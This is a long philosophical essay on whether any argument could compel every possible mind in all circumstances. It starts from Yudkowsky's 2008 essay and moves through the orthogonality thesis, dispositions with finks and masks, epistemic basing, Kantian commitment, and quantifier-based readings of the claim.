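# Whether any argument can compel all minds in all circumstances

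## The claim that no argument persuades every possible mind

Some arguments change far more minds than others. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers persuades almost everyone who follows it, while arguments about the right rate of income tax persuade hardly anyone who didn't already half agree. A *universally compelling* argument would bring every possible mind that encountered it to believe its conclusion or act on it, whatever that mind believed or wanted beforehand. The claim discussed here is that no such argument exists, even among those nobody has found yet.

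Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, holds that no argument persuades every possible mind. He made the claim in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a short essay published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 26 June 2008. Most later discussion of the claim starts from this essay. LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts it, lists posts linking to it from as late as May 2026.

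### Disagreement and the ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky begins by describing two sorts of people. Some are calm about the idea that a possible mind might never agree with them, in some cases because they regard every claim, "the sky is blue" as much as "murder is wrong", as personal opinion. Others cannot accept a disagreement that could not be resolved even in principle. They feel that if nothing could persuade somebody that the sky is blue, then "the sky is blue" is merely an opinion the rest of us happen to hold.

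He thinks the second group is wrong to tie truth to universal persuasion. He concludes that no argument would persuade every physically possible mind, so the existence of such an argument cannot be what makes a belief valid, rational or objective. His reason is that minds are physical systems, and for any system that assents on hearing an argument, somebody could in principle build another that does not. This rules out one account of objectivity, and he leaves finding a better one to other essays.

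Yudkowsky thinks people expect a universal argument because they imagine what he calls a ghost in the machine. He had introduced this idea earlier the same month, in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), with stories about beginners learning to program. Some wrote requests to the computer in their programs' comments, which computers skip. Another wrote a program that printed a total before calculating it, and he protested that the computer should have put the steps in the obvious order. These students imagined someone inside the computer who reads the instructions, understands their purpose and uses common sense.

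Yudkowsky argues that the same picture lies behind a common reaction to building a well-behaved AI, which is that an AI able to edit its own code would remove any constraint its makers had put there. He says there is no agent in the machine apart from the program, so the decision to remove a constraint would itself have to follow from the code. The chess computer Deep Blue found better moves than its programmers could have, but every one of those moves followed from the code they had written.

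If the ghost did exist and had at its centre what the essay describes as an "irreducible core of reasonableness", universal arguments might exist too. However badly a mind's makers had programmed it, the right argument would reach the core, which would overrule the faulty code. Without the ghost, a mind is a mechanism whose construction determines how it responds to arguments. Yudkowsky therefore writes, in the sentence people remember the essay for, that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of "minds that process arguments".

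Philosophers sometimes want to trace every belief back through its justifications until they reach an argument that would convince a student who assumed nothing at all. Yudkowsky considers this imagined student a more respectable version of the ghost in the machine. He argues that a mind stripped of every assumption would be as unable to reason as a rock, rather than ideally open-minded.

This explains why people might believe in universal arguments on bad grounds, but it doesn't show that there are no good grounds. A person could reject the ghost in the machine entirely and still hold that nothing counts as a mind unless it responds to at least some reasons. Yudkowsky also concedes that some chains of argument might compel every neurologically intact human being, and says only that this is hardly the same thing philosophically as compelling every possible mind.

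### The people Yudkowsky had in mind

The essay is part of a debate about how to make artificial intelligence safe. It cites the novelist John C. Wright and Marc Geddes as examples of people who expected any sufficiently advanced AI to discover one great moral principle on its own, so that nobody would need to program it in. Wright had spent tens of pages of the third novel in his *Golden Age* trilogy on a morality that must persuade any AI. Yudkowsky sees this as a dream of issuing commands that no advanced mind could disobey.

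Yudkowsky is gentler with people who hoped that an AI without built-in aims would become virtuous on its own, perhaps in ways its makers could not have imagined. His examples are John K. Clark, Richard Hollerith (with a question mark) and himself, as "Eliezer1996". *Ghosts in the Machine* had already given his answer, which is that a computer chip told to do whatever it wants does nothing, because nobody has built any wants into it.

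Eliezer1996's reasoning survives in an old message archive. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) observed that we pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue in order to stop an itch. Such a chain eventually ends in a goal that evolution or upbringing put there without justification. He argued that a being much more intelligent than we are would routinely question all its goals, and so would form the idea of a goal that justifies itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life, and saw no reason why it should differ between observers. If it could override the goals a being started with, then future superintelligences, which he called Powers, "will be ethical". The argument depends almost entirely on a justified goal being able to override built-in ones, an ability the ghost was later supposed to provide.

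The philosopher Nick Bostrom challenged Yudkowsky on this point two years later. Bostrom granted that a sufficiently intelligent being might be able to recognise good and bad, but he wrote that whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was a different question. He therefore wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" and said that programmers should make an AI seek correct answers instead of giving it a particular set.

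By 2008 Yudkowsky had moved much nearer to Bostrom's view. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he explained that he used to treat "should" as a kind of pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. He had never noticed that he was assuming this. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* is therefore in good part a recantation, which may be why it argues so forcefully against a position that many of its readers did not think anyone held. Hollerith, at least, conceded in the comments that it would be foolish to launch an AI and leave it to figure out morality afterwards, since its creators cannot avoid making a real moral choice.

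### Arguments, degrees of belief and wants

A few ordinary notions from logic, probability and the theory of choice carry most of the debate.

An argument consists of *premises* and a *conclusion* they are meant to support. In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky borrows an example that Lewis Carroll took from Euclid. The first premise is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and the second is that two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion is that those two sides are equal to each other.

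An argument is *valid* if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. "All metals sink in water; sodium is a metal; so sodium sinks in water" is valid but not sound, because sodium floats, which makes the first premise false. A reader can therefore accept that a conclusion follows and still reject it by denying a premise. Carroll's dialogue mentions such a reader, and Achilles advises him to give up Euclid.

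*Modus ponens* is the rule that lets a reasoner infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". For example, a reasoner who accepts "if the shop is open, the light is on" and "the shop is open" can infer that the light is on. Yudkowsky stresses that using this rule is something a mind does, in addition to accepting statements. A rock with both premises carved into it will never infer that the light is on.

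Much reasoning deals in likelihoods, and for that philosophers treat *probability* as a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Say a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and you give each possibility a probability of 1/2. That starting figure is your *prior*. The coin lands heads. A two-headed coin does this every time and a fair one half the time, so by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, your probability that the coin has two heads becomes

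(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

A friend who first gave the two-headed coin only 1 chance in 100 sees the same toss, applies the same rule, and ends at about 2 in 100. Neither of you has made a mistake. A long enough run of heads would bring your estimates together, though it is harder to say whether evidence does this for reasoners in general.

Wants are separate from beliefs. An agent has a *preference* for one outcome over another if it ranks the first higher and, given the choice, tends to pick it. A woman who prefers walking to work over catching the bus may accept a colleague's proof that the bus is quicker and still walk, because she never cared about speed. Bostrom's doubt in 1998 concerned the same gap between belief and preference on a larger scale.

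The *space of possible minds* is the imagined collection of every mind that could exist, of which actual minds are a small sample. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), published the day before his essay on arguments, maps this space. It places all of humanity in one tiny dot, because a species that reproduces sexually cannot vary very much and we all share a brain architecture. The dot sits inside a region of minds that may be far more intelligent than ours but that we would still recognise as people. A larger region includes whatever such people might grow into, and all other minds lie outside it. Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might resemble each other less than you resemble a petunia.

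People easily forget that human minds occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, because they have never been outside that part. LessWrong's *Mind design space* points out that you can assume a good deal about a complete stranger, such as that she feels anger and happiness, has the usual senses, and speaks a language. You can also roughly predict what will happen if you snatch her bag. You can't assume any of this about a mind picked from anywhere in the space, and Yudkowsky advises distrusting any sentence that begins "all minds" or "no minds".

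He mentions one way to avoid this conclusion, which is to define anything that fails to reason properly as not a mind, but he plainly thinks little of it. It deserves more consideration than he gives it, because how much a system must do to count as a mind is a real dispute, and several of the best replies to him depend on it. As a starting point, a possible mind can be any system that could physically exist and has beliefs or makes decisions.

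### What readers took the claim to mean

The essay has few worked examples and was part of a series on the foundations of ethics, so many people read it as a claim about ethics. In the autumn of 2013, Chris Hallquist, a LessWrong contributor, discovered how common this reading was. When he remarked in a discussion that Yudkowsky's claim covered mathematics and science as well as morality, an astonished commenter replied that of course those fields have universally compelling arguments. Someone else reported that people had cited the essay to them as a decisive refutation of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

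Hallquist (2013), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, illustrated the claim with examples of possible minds. Some do not use modus ponens, some expect a thing to happen less often the more often it has happened, and some start from a prior that no evidence ever shifts. He added that anyone who still believes in objective facts about the age of the earth, despite such minds, has no reason to treat morality differently.

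Hallquist is surely right that Yudkowsky meant the claim to have wide scope, since Yudkowsky's first example is the colour of the sky. But the top reply argued that the two sides were using one phrase for two things. If a universally compelling argument has to convince even a rock, or a mind without modus ponens, then no subject has any, and few people will be troubled by that. If it only has to persuade every sufficiently sane and intelligent mind, then the arguments for relativity and quantum mechanics probably qualify. On this second reading, it is still interesting that there might be no argument that would bring an intelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips to value life or justice. Hallquist came to suspect that some of the people troubled by his post were really troubled by this idea, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost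 any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake).

Another reader was suspicious of the phrase "sufficiently sane". If it just means "reasons in the ways our arguments rely on", then the claim that the arguments persuade all sane minds is true by definition and uninformative. A third answered that you can define sanity independently, as a strong enough tendency to reach true conclusions from many kinds of evidence, and then discover that modus ponens is useful to sane minds.

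The same dispute had appeared earlier in the comments on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. One commenter suggested that it attacked a straw man, since nobody denies that irrational minds are possible, and that the view worth attacking was that some arguments would compel any sufficiently rational mind. Someone replied that few people would say their arguments ought to convince everyone, but most argue as though they would.

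These readers agree about nearly all the facts but disagree about what *compelling* and *all* mean. The first question is whether a compelling argument must actually change a mind, or whether it is enough that the mind would be making a mistake if it did not change. The second is whether *all* includes every physical system that makes decisions, only rational minds, or only human ones. They also disagree about how many of the circumstances in which each mind might meet the argument *all* includes.

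## What it means for an argument to compel a mind

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* treats persuasion as a physical event. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with a transistor whose output of +3 volts means that the mind has just assented to an argument. An argument persuades this mind if presenting it would cause that output. This sense of "compelling" is easier to define than the sense in which a mind merely ought to be persuaded, though defining it still takes several attempts.

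### An argument, a mind and a circumstance

As a first definition, an argument compels a mind in a circumstance if presenting it there would bring the mind to believe the conclusion or act on it. Changing the argument, the mind or the circumstance can change whether this happens. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes compels a mathematician at her desk, but not when she is asleep, and it doesn't compel a dog in any circumstance. Because the definition concerns what would happen if the argument were presented, an argument can be compelling before anybody has thought of it, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody has ever struck it.

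Philosophers call fragility a *disposition*, a readiness to respond in a certain way to a certain trigger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on dispositions, words like "fragile" leave both the trigger and the response vague. Striking a glass seems to be the right sort of trigger, but perhaps twisting it is too, and a fragile house of cards collapses without anything in it breaking. "Compelling" is also vague about both the trigger and the response. People who call an argument compelling rarely explain how one has to present it, or whether they expect it to produce a belief or an action.

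The definition above relies on an "if", and David Lewis showed that dispositions are harder to define this way than they look. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who likes a fragile glass and resolves that if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that stops it breaking. He has done nothing to the glass yet, so it is as fragile as every other glass from the same production line, but it would not break if struck. Alexander Bird added cases in which the glass stays fragile throughout and something else blocks the effect, such as the shock-absorbing device in *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*.

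The same things can happen to a listener. Suppose a man could easily follow a certain proof, but his bodyguard will knock him out as soon as anybody starts to recite it, or his phone will ring at the crucial step. In both cases he is disposed to accept the proof but wouldn't accept it. The plain "if" is still the better choice for the question about all minds, because bodyguards and phones are part of the circumstances. The proof compels the man except when his bodyguard is in the room.

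Lewis also discusses dispositions that two things share. If he and a certain disc came together, he would have a sensation of yellow. One can describe this as the disc's disposition to influence him or as his disposition to respond to the disc, and it usually doesn't matter which. Arguments and minds share dispositions in this way, so Yudkowsky overstates his point when he treats compulsion as a property of minds and not of arguments. Changing either the mind or the argument may change the outcome. But he is right that an argument's power to persuade depends on the sort of mind that receives it.

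### Persuading somebody twice

An argument can compel a mind without changing it. Suppose a student reads Euclid's proof on Monday and becomes convinced. On Tuesday she rereads it and follows it just as well, but her mind doesn't change because she is already convinced. If compelling a mind required changing it, the proof would not compel her on Tuesday. Since any mind might meet an argument a second time, no argument could compel even one mind in every circumstance. Yudkowsky's claim would then be true merely because of how "compel" was defined.

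We can fix this by counting an argument as compelling if it brings about *or sustains* the belief or action. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have worked out what sustaining involves to explain what makes a belief rest on one reason rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares sustaining a belief to the way a rope holds a hanging plant in position. On Tuesday, the student's understanding of the proof keeps her belief in place, although the second reading adds nothing to the first.

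Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes an account on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief or give it up on losing that reason. This test works for a student who knows only one proof of a theorem, but it fails for a student who knows two, because she would still believe the theorem if she found a flaw in one of them, even if either proof alone could sustain her belief. A better test is whether the argument would sustain the belief if the person had no other reasons for it.

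The definition also needs "brings about." Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but have no idea how they learned it. Whatever once persuaded them no longer sustains the belief.

In 1971 the American philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a case in which someone has an argument for what he believes, but the argument does not compel him to believe it. The evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everybody assumes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because fortune-telling cards, in which he has absolute faith, indicate it. He then discovers a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent of that murder, and he recognises that it does. But the murders were so grisly that he badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and without his faith in the cards, this wish would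 stop the reasoning from convincing him.

Lehrer thought the reasoning still gives the lawyer knowledge, but Alvin Goldman, another epistemologist, found this unconvincing. Whoever is right about knowledge, the reasoning does not compel the lawyer, because it neither produced his belief nor could sustain it. So someone can follow an argument and believe its conclusion without being compelled by it.

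### Belief and action

In a 2013 forum discussion about moral facts, one commenter gave an example of an argument that convinces people without changing what they do: if you do 13 push-ups now, you will have done a prime number of push-ups. Everyone who knows what a prime number is accepts this, but almost nobody does the push-ups. The commenter compared it with the warning that if you drink and drive, you could kill someone. This does stop people, though not all of them, because most people don't want to kill anyone. The commenter expected almost any rational agent to believe the warning, given enough evidence, but thought that only a tiny fraction of possible agents would change their plans because of it, since it is irrelevant to a mind that doesn't care whether it kills people.

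An argument can therefore compel belief without compelling action. The drink-driving argument leads to a decision only because the listener wishes not to kill. One could add that wish to the argument as a premise ("you do not want to kill anyone"), but the premise would be false of the people who most need persuading. The standard theory of rational choice also makes action depend on wants, because it has agents weigh outcomes by their probability and by how much they prefer them.

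People can also act on an argument without believing its conclusion. A skater who is unconvinced by an argument that the ice is too thin may still stay off the pond because being wrong could kill her. Conversely, a man might accept every word of an argument against drink-driving, want nobody to get hurt, and still drive home because by then he is drunk. Even an argument that compelled belief in every possible mind would not settle Bostrom's doubt about motivation.

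### Causes that are not reasons

So far the definition concerns only what happens after somebody presents an argument, so it is too broad. A lecturer might shout, in Finnish, an argument that somebody is shouting. A listener who knows no Finnish would believe the conclusion at once, and the presentation would have caused the belief. Or someone might print an argument that whales are fish on paper soaked in a drug that makes anyone who touches it believe that whales are fish. If these cases count, a machine that could rewire any mind while reciting a syllogism would make that syllogism universally compelling, even though the machine would work equally well while reciting anything else.

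A purely causal definition therefore fails to separate arguments from everything else that affects minds. Requiring that the belief come from understanding what the argument states would exclude the shout and the drug, but some hypnotic phrases would still qualify. Suppose a hypnotist has trained a man so that whenever he understands a remark about wilted lettuce, he believes that his football team will win twelve games. The man has to understand the remark for the trick to work, although nothing in it bears on football.

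The lettuce and the football come from a similar case by John Turri, which Sylvan discusses in *Epistemic Reasons II* (2016), where a malfunction in a man's brain takes the place of the hypnotist. Sylvan distinguishes a reason *why* somebody has a belief from that person's own reason for holding it. When a brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into Jessie's head, the lesion explains them, but she has no reasons of her own for them. Bobby, who expects to see an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so, does have a reason of his own, though a terrible one.

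A proof learned by rote falls on Jessie's side of this line. A pupil can recite Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes perfectly without knowing why it multiplies some primes together and adds one. She believes the theorem because her teacher told her it was true. The proof does not compel her, but the argument that her teacher is usually right about mathematics does.

An example in *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) helps show what Bobby does that the hypnotist's subject doesn't. A woman looking for her keys reasons that they are in her bag or her jacket, and that they aren't in her jacket, so they are in her bag. On a view McHugh and Way trace to Paul Boghossian and others, she must *take* her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The philosopher Nicholas Shea similarly says that the conclusion doesn't simply turn up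 in her mind, since she appreciates in some way that it follows.

McHugh and Way reject this view if taking means having a further belief that the premises support the conclusion. Children and animals seem able to reason without any concept of support. The further belief would also have to be rational, and if making it rational took another inference, nobody could start reasoning. They find it more plausible that a reasoner *treats* her premises as supporting the conclusion, which means handling them in a way that would be appropriate only if they supported it. A small child who finds the jacket empty and turns to the bag does this without any opinion about evidence.

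Turri's own solution is that the belief must come from a settled habit of thought, such as trusting one's eyes or using modus ponens. This deals with the brain malfunction, which was a fluke. Sylvan doubts that it deals with everything, because a person might have such a habit and disown it, convinced that there is no connection between the belief and what sets it off. No account of the difference between causes and reasons has won general agreement, but treating the premises as support is enough to give a usable definition:

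*An argument compels a mind in a circumstance if, were somebody to present it there, the mind's grasp of it would bring about or sustain belief in the conclusion, or action on it, with the mind treating the premises as support.*

The definition does not require the support to be real. A gambler may reason that black is due because red has come up ten times in a row. He treats the run of reds as support, and his argument compels him. Arguments that we would consider gibberish could compel a mind with very different habits of inference.

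### Persuasion and rational commitment

The gambler's argument is invalid but persuades many people. A sound proof may also fail to persuade anyone because it is too long to follow. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, distinguishes an argument, which is a set of propositions, from inference, which is the psychological step from one belief to another. Validity and soundness concern the propositions and don't depend on anyone's psychology. Whether an argument compels a particular mind depends on whether that mind would take the step.

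Rational commitment has something in common with each. An argument commits a mind if rejecting it would be a mistake by standards that bind that mind, whether or not the argument moves it. Commitment can depend on what the mind already believes. The woman who believes both premises about her keys is committed to the conclusion, but her husband isn't, because he suspects the keys are in the car. Yet a commitment need not affect what a mind thinks or does. McHugh and Way point out that a belief commits you to many of its logical consequences, not all of which you believe. Lehrer's lawyer is also committed by reasoning that could not have moved him.

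In May 2013 a reader who had spent years studying Kant's ethics objected on a forum that Yudkowsky's essay ignores this distinction. Kant held that one moral command, the *categorical imperative*, binds every rational agent whatever it wants. In its best-known form, it tells you to act only on principles that you could will everybody to follow. The reader said Kant's claim was that everybody is committed to this imperative, whether they admit it or not, and that Kant never claimed you could get anybody to agree by explaining it, regardless of their starting view. According to the reader, nobody of significance had ever claimed that, so refuting it was trivial.

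The reader is right about Kant, but "nobody" is an overstatement. The younger Yudkowsky and John C. Wright both expected actual persuasion, though neither is a significant figure in the history of ethics.

A critic in the same discussion replied that "committed" only moves the problem to another word, and asked for an explanation that used neither "rational" nor "committed". The critic's best guess was that a mind is committed to whatever it would believe after reflection, with accurate information and much more intelligence. This makes commitment a prediction again, now about an improved version of the mind. The critic thought the prediction was plainly false as a claim about all possible minds, which include minds that want only paperclips.

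The Kantian reader then proposed that an argument is universally compelling if no mind with coherent beliefs has reasons to reject it, so that a mind could reject it only by believing a contradiction. The first half of this definition fails as it stands. If an eminent logician told you, wrongly, that a good proof contained an error, you would have a reason to reject the proof and no contradiction among your beliefs. The second half is more promising because it relies on a definite standard, consistency, rather than on a prediction about who will be persuaded.

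In reply, the critic described a mind that starts with an overwhelming prior against the conclusion. It gives up every belief that conflicts with this prior, even Bayes's rule or parts of mathematics if necessary, until its beliefs are consistent. If a valid argument leads from P and Q to R, nobody can consistently believe P and Q and deny R, but one can usually deny both Q and R. Consistency forces every mind to accept R only if no mind can consistently deny the premises. Very few premises other than the laws of logic meet this condition. For example, someone can consistently deny that the earth is old by supposing that a prankster planted the fossils.

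By this definition, the arguments for the age of the earth are not universally compelling. Neither are moral arguments, unless rejecting morality turns out to involve a contradiction. The Kantian reader accepted the burden of showing this contradiction and maintained that a mind has certain commitments simply by being a mind. The reader added that Kant's moral claim covers only minds capable of action, and that modern Kantians look for the relevant commitments in what acting requires.

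The critic also complained that some minds might not accept the law of non-contradiction, so the definition settles in advance which minds an argument has to persuade. One could draw the line anywhere between counting a tape recorder that shouts bad arithmetic as a mind and counting only one's own brain. This complaint is weaker than it sounds, since any claim about all minds has to specify what counts as a mind, and consistency is a less arbitrary criterion than most. But the critic was right to ask for an explanation, because calling a mind committed holds it to some standard, and people who reject Kant's conclusion usually deny that his standard binds everybody.

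### Arguments as coercion

Nothing happens to people who ignore their rational commitments. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made fun of this in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), in a passage that Schmidtz quotes in *Robert Nozick* (2002). Nozick describes philosophical argument as a coercive activity, an attempt to make somebody believe something whether he wants to or not. But philosophers can impose only a weak penalty, the label "irrational", and anyone who doesn't mind it can "skip away happily maintaining his previous belief". Even an argument he couldn't possibly answer might fail, because he could sit in silence, smiling. Nozick suggests that perhaps philosophers need arguments so powerful that they set up reverberations in the brain, and anybody who refuses to accept the conclusion dies.

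By the definition above, even this argument would not compel everybody. Every survivor would believe the conclusion, but anyone who died refusing it would never have believed it. A listener who knew about the reverberations might try very hard to believe, but he would do so to survive, not because of the premises, so the argument would work much as the drug did.

Nozick was joking about the deaths, but he seriously objected to coercing belief. *Explaining Nozick*, an article in Reason magazine, quotes him asking whether forcing beliefs on people is a nice way to behave. He thought it could not improve them, any more than you can force someone to be free. He preferred philosophy in which the reader explores ideas alongside the author and moves only when ready, perhaps on a second reading. Schmidtz quotes his remark that such a book "could not convince everybody of what it says" and would not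 try. Nozick admitted that his own book fell short of this ideal. Other philosophers have kept arguing for conclusions but set a lower standard for their arguments. Peter van Inwagen, for example, judges an argument by whether it would convince an ideal audience of neutral listeners.

Nozick's description of argument as coercive fits some seminars better than it fits arguments in general. A threat works only if its victim wants to avoid the harm, so someone who didn't mind dying could ignore a death threat. But a proof can convince someone who understands it even if she hates the conclusion and nobody is pressing her to accept it. Similarly, looking out of the window can convince you that it is raining when you had hoped for sun, and we don't usually think of that as coercion.

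## How the answer changes between all minds and all circumstances

The definition of compelling involves an argument, a mind and a circumstance, so we can write C(A, m, c) for "argument A compels mind m in circumstance c". Anyone who claims that some argument compels everybody has to say whether they mean in every circumstance or only in a favourable one, and whether the same argument has to work on all minds. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". Their order matters, because every lock can have a key that opens it without a single key opening every lock.

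| Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total compulsion | ∃A ∀m ∀c C(A, m, c) | A single argument compels every mind in every circumstance. |
| Universal reach | ∃A ∀m ∃c C(A, m, c) | A single argument compels every mind in at least one circumstance, which may differ from mind to mind. |
| One constant mind | ∃A ∃m ∀c C(A, m, c) | Some argument compels at least one mind in every circumstance. |
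| Always persuadable | ∀m ∀c ∃A C(A, m, c) | Whatever the mind and whatever its circumstance, some argument or other compels it there. |
| Sometimes persuadable | ∀m ∃A ∃c C(A, m, c) | For every mind, some argument compels it in some circumstance. |

Total compulsion entails the other four claims, as long as at least one mind and one circumstance exist. If a single argument has universal reach, or if every mind is always persuadable, then every mind is sometimes persuadable. No other entailments hold. Suppose that, in all circumstances, one believer accepts only arguments from scripture and another accepts only arguments from experiments. Both are always persuadable, but no single argument persuades both.

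One mind that fails to accept Euclid's proof in one circumstance is enough to show that the proof lacks total compulsion. A mathematician in a deep sleep is an example, and since no argument can persuade her in that state, no argument has total compulsion. Showing that the proof lacks universal reach is harder, because that requires a mind that would not accept the proof in any circumstance.

Yudkowsky's formula for a universal claim is "All minds m: X(m)", which has no variable for circumstances. He concludes in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that for every argument there is a possible mind that "doesn't buy it". This could mean that no argument has total compulsion (compels every mind in all circumstances) or that none has universal reach (compels every mind in at least some circumstances). If he means only that no argument has total compulsion, the example of the sleeping mathematician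 proves him right, and the readers who called his claim trivial have a point. But he is writing about people who can't bear a disagreement that persists "even in principle", and people aren't bothered when someone who is asleep doesn't accept an argument. He must mean that for every argument some mind would reject it in all circumstances, or ∀A ∃m ∀c ¬C(A, m, c), where ¬ means "not".

### Two arguments, three minds and three circumstances

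A small model with two arguments makes the differences easier to see. One is Euclid's proof. The other is that the timetable lists a train at nine and trains on the timetable run, so a train will leave at nine.

Ruth is an ordinary reasoner who can follow both arguments. A second mind, Yes, takes in whatever anybody presents to it, treats the premises as support and believes the conclusion, and its wiring keeps doing this even in its sleep. A third mind, No, also takes in every argument but never believes anything as a result. (Some philosophers would deny that Yes and No are minds at all, but the model counts them.)

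Each mind may be attentive, asleep, or awake with misleading counter-evidence. In the third case, a stationmaster has mistakenly said that the timetable went out of date last week. The table shows which arguments compel each mind in each circumstance.

| | Attentive | Asleep | Misleading counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Both | Neither | The proof only |
| Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| No | Neither | Neither | Neither |

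Of the five claims, only "one constant mind" is true here, because of the mind Yes. The mind No is enough to make the other four false. If we remove No, both arguments have universal reach, since each compels Yes at any time and Ruth when she is attentive. Total compulsion still fails because Ruth sleeps.

If we also remove sleep, Euclid's proof achieves total compulsion, because nothing the stationmaster said casts doubt on a proof about primes. If we then add a circumstance in which an eminent mathematician wrongly tells Ruth that the proof contains an error, total compulsion fails again. Ruth is still always persuadable, because the train argument works on her when she doubts the proof, and the proof works when she doubts the timetable.

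### Why the most gullible mind is the most constant

For any argument, we can describe a mind that is wired to accept it in every circumstance. This doesn't count in the argument's favour, because a mind wired to accept every argument would just as reliably accept one that there are only seven primes.

Ruth lacks this constancy because she sleeps and sometimes gets distracted. If she already accepts the theorem, she still believes it while asleep, because to have a belief, as Mumford puts it in *Dispositions* (1998), is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. But reading the proof aloud to her while she sleeps neither produces this belief nor helps sustain it.

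She responds differently to the stationmaster because she is reasoning well. Philosophers call his remark a *defeater*, information that cancels the support the premises would otherwise give. The timetable still lists a train at nine, but this is no longer a good reason to expect one. If the train argument compelled her in every circumstance, she would wait on the platform even after reading that the line had closed.

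Arguments from evidence therefore can't compel, in all circumstances, all minds that reason well, at least if those minds can meet defeaters. A mathematical proof is less vulnerable to defeaters, because no new fact could make its conclusion false while its premises are true. But even a good mathematician can have reason to doubt that she has followed a long proof correctly, especially when a better mathematician tells her she hasn't.

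### Being disposed to accept an argument

Like the man whose bodyguard keeps him from hearing a proof, Ruth remains disposed all night to accept Euclid's proof, although she wouldn't accept it if someone recited it then. Philosophers have names for the kinds of interference that can cause this. One is a *fink*, such as Lewis's sorcerer, which removes a disposition just when something would trigger it.

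C. B. Martin, who introduced the idea, used a live wire as his example. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) describes the attached device, which cuts the wire off from the generator whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, meaning it is disposed to conduct a current when touched, but it would not conduct one if you touched it.

A *mask* blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Mark Johnston describes a fragile glass cup with packing inside it. A blow normally breaks a few bonds in the glass, then deforms the cup, and then shatters it. The packing prevents the deformation, so the cup survives, though it is as fragile as before. Bird calls masks *antidotes*, because someone who has taken an antidote can swallow a poison and live, even though the poison is just as poisonous.

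Both finks and masks can stop a person from accepting an argument. A student who panics at the first line of algebra and forgets how to multiply out a bracket has lost her disposition to accept the proof, so her panic is a fink. If a drill in the street makes her lose her place, she keeps the disposition, so the noise is a mask. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give a similar example of a person who forgets to carry a digit because of a loud noise but is still following the rule for addition.

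The stationmaster's remark seems to me neither a fink nor a mask, because it doesn't interfere with Ruth's reasoning. She was disposed to accept the train argument only when she had no evidence against it.

Because of finks and masks, someone could give up total compulsion and claim instead that every mind is disposed to accept a certain argument. How strong this claim is depends on what a disposition is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it meets the trigger. Ruth easily passes this test for Euclid's proof if we count mostly cases in which she is awake. But there are infinitely many possible cases, and nobody has found a clear way to say in what proportion of them she would accept the proof.

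Interference from inside a mind is harder to classify. Yudkowsky imagines a trapdoor under the transistor that registers a mind's assent. Just as the mind is about to assent, a little grey man climbs out and reverses the transistor's output, so the mind does not assent. One could reply that this mind is disposed to accept the argument and that the grey man masks the disposition.

Handfield and Bird give good reasons to reject this reply. They argue that if a sorcerer builds his protective spell permanently into a glass, the glass is not fragile. They also compare two men who drink milk. Joon is lactose intolerant and takes an antidote by mixing an enzyme that digests lactose into his drink. Jim's body makes the enzyme naturally, and nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant but has a built-in antidote. Similarly, a mind with a grey man permanently inside it is not disposed to assent.

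The answer depends on which object we are describing. In another of their examples, a pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but the system of uranium, control rods and a working safety mechanism is not. The mind may well be disposed to assent without its grey man, but the mind Yudkowsky describes includes him.

Michael Fara thinks an internal mask is possible if it is temporary. If lemons give you a stomach ache, a glass of milk may protect you for an hour without removing your disposition to get one, whereas an operation on your gut would remove it. Handfield and Bird doubt his judgement about the milk but are willing to grant it. If it is granted, a drunk man may still be disposed to add correctly. But nobody is disposed to give the right answer to a sum that takes two hundred years to work out, since human bodies don't last that long. By the same reasoning, no human is disposed to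 accept a proof that takes three centuries to read.

### Adding "under normal conditions"

Philosophers of science have long distrusted clauses like "under normal conditions", the obvious way to deal with sleepers and drills when claiming that an argument compels every mind. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, quote a dilemma that Marc Lange attributes to Carl Hempel: many statements we accept as laws are false if taken literally, but empty if protected with an open-ended clause.

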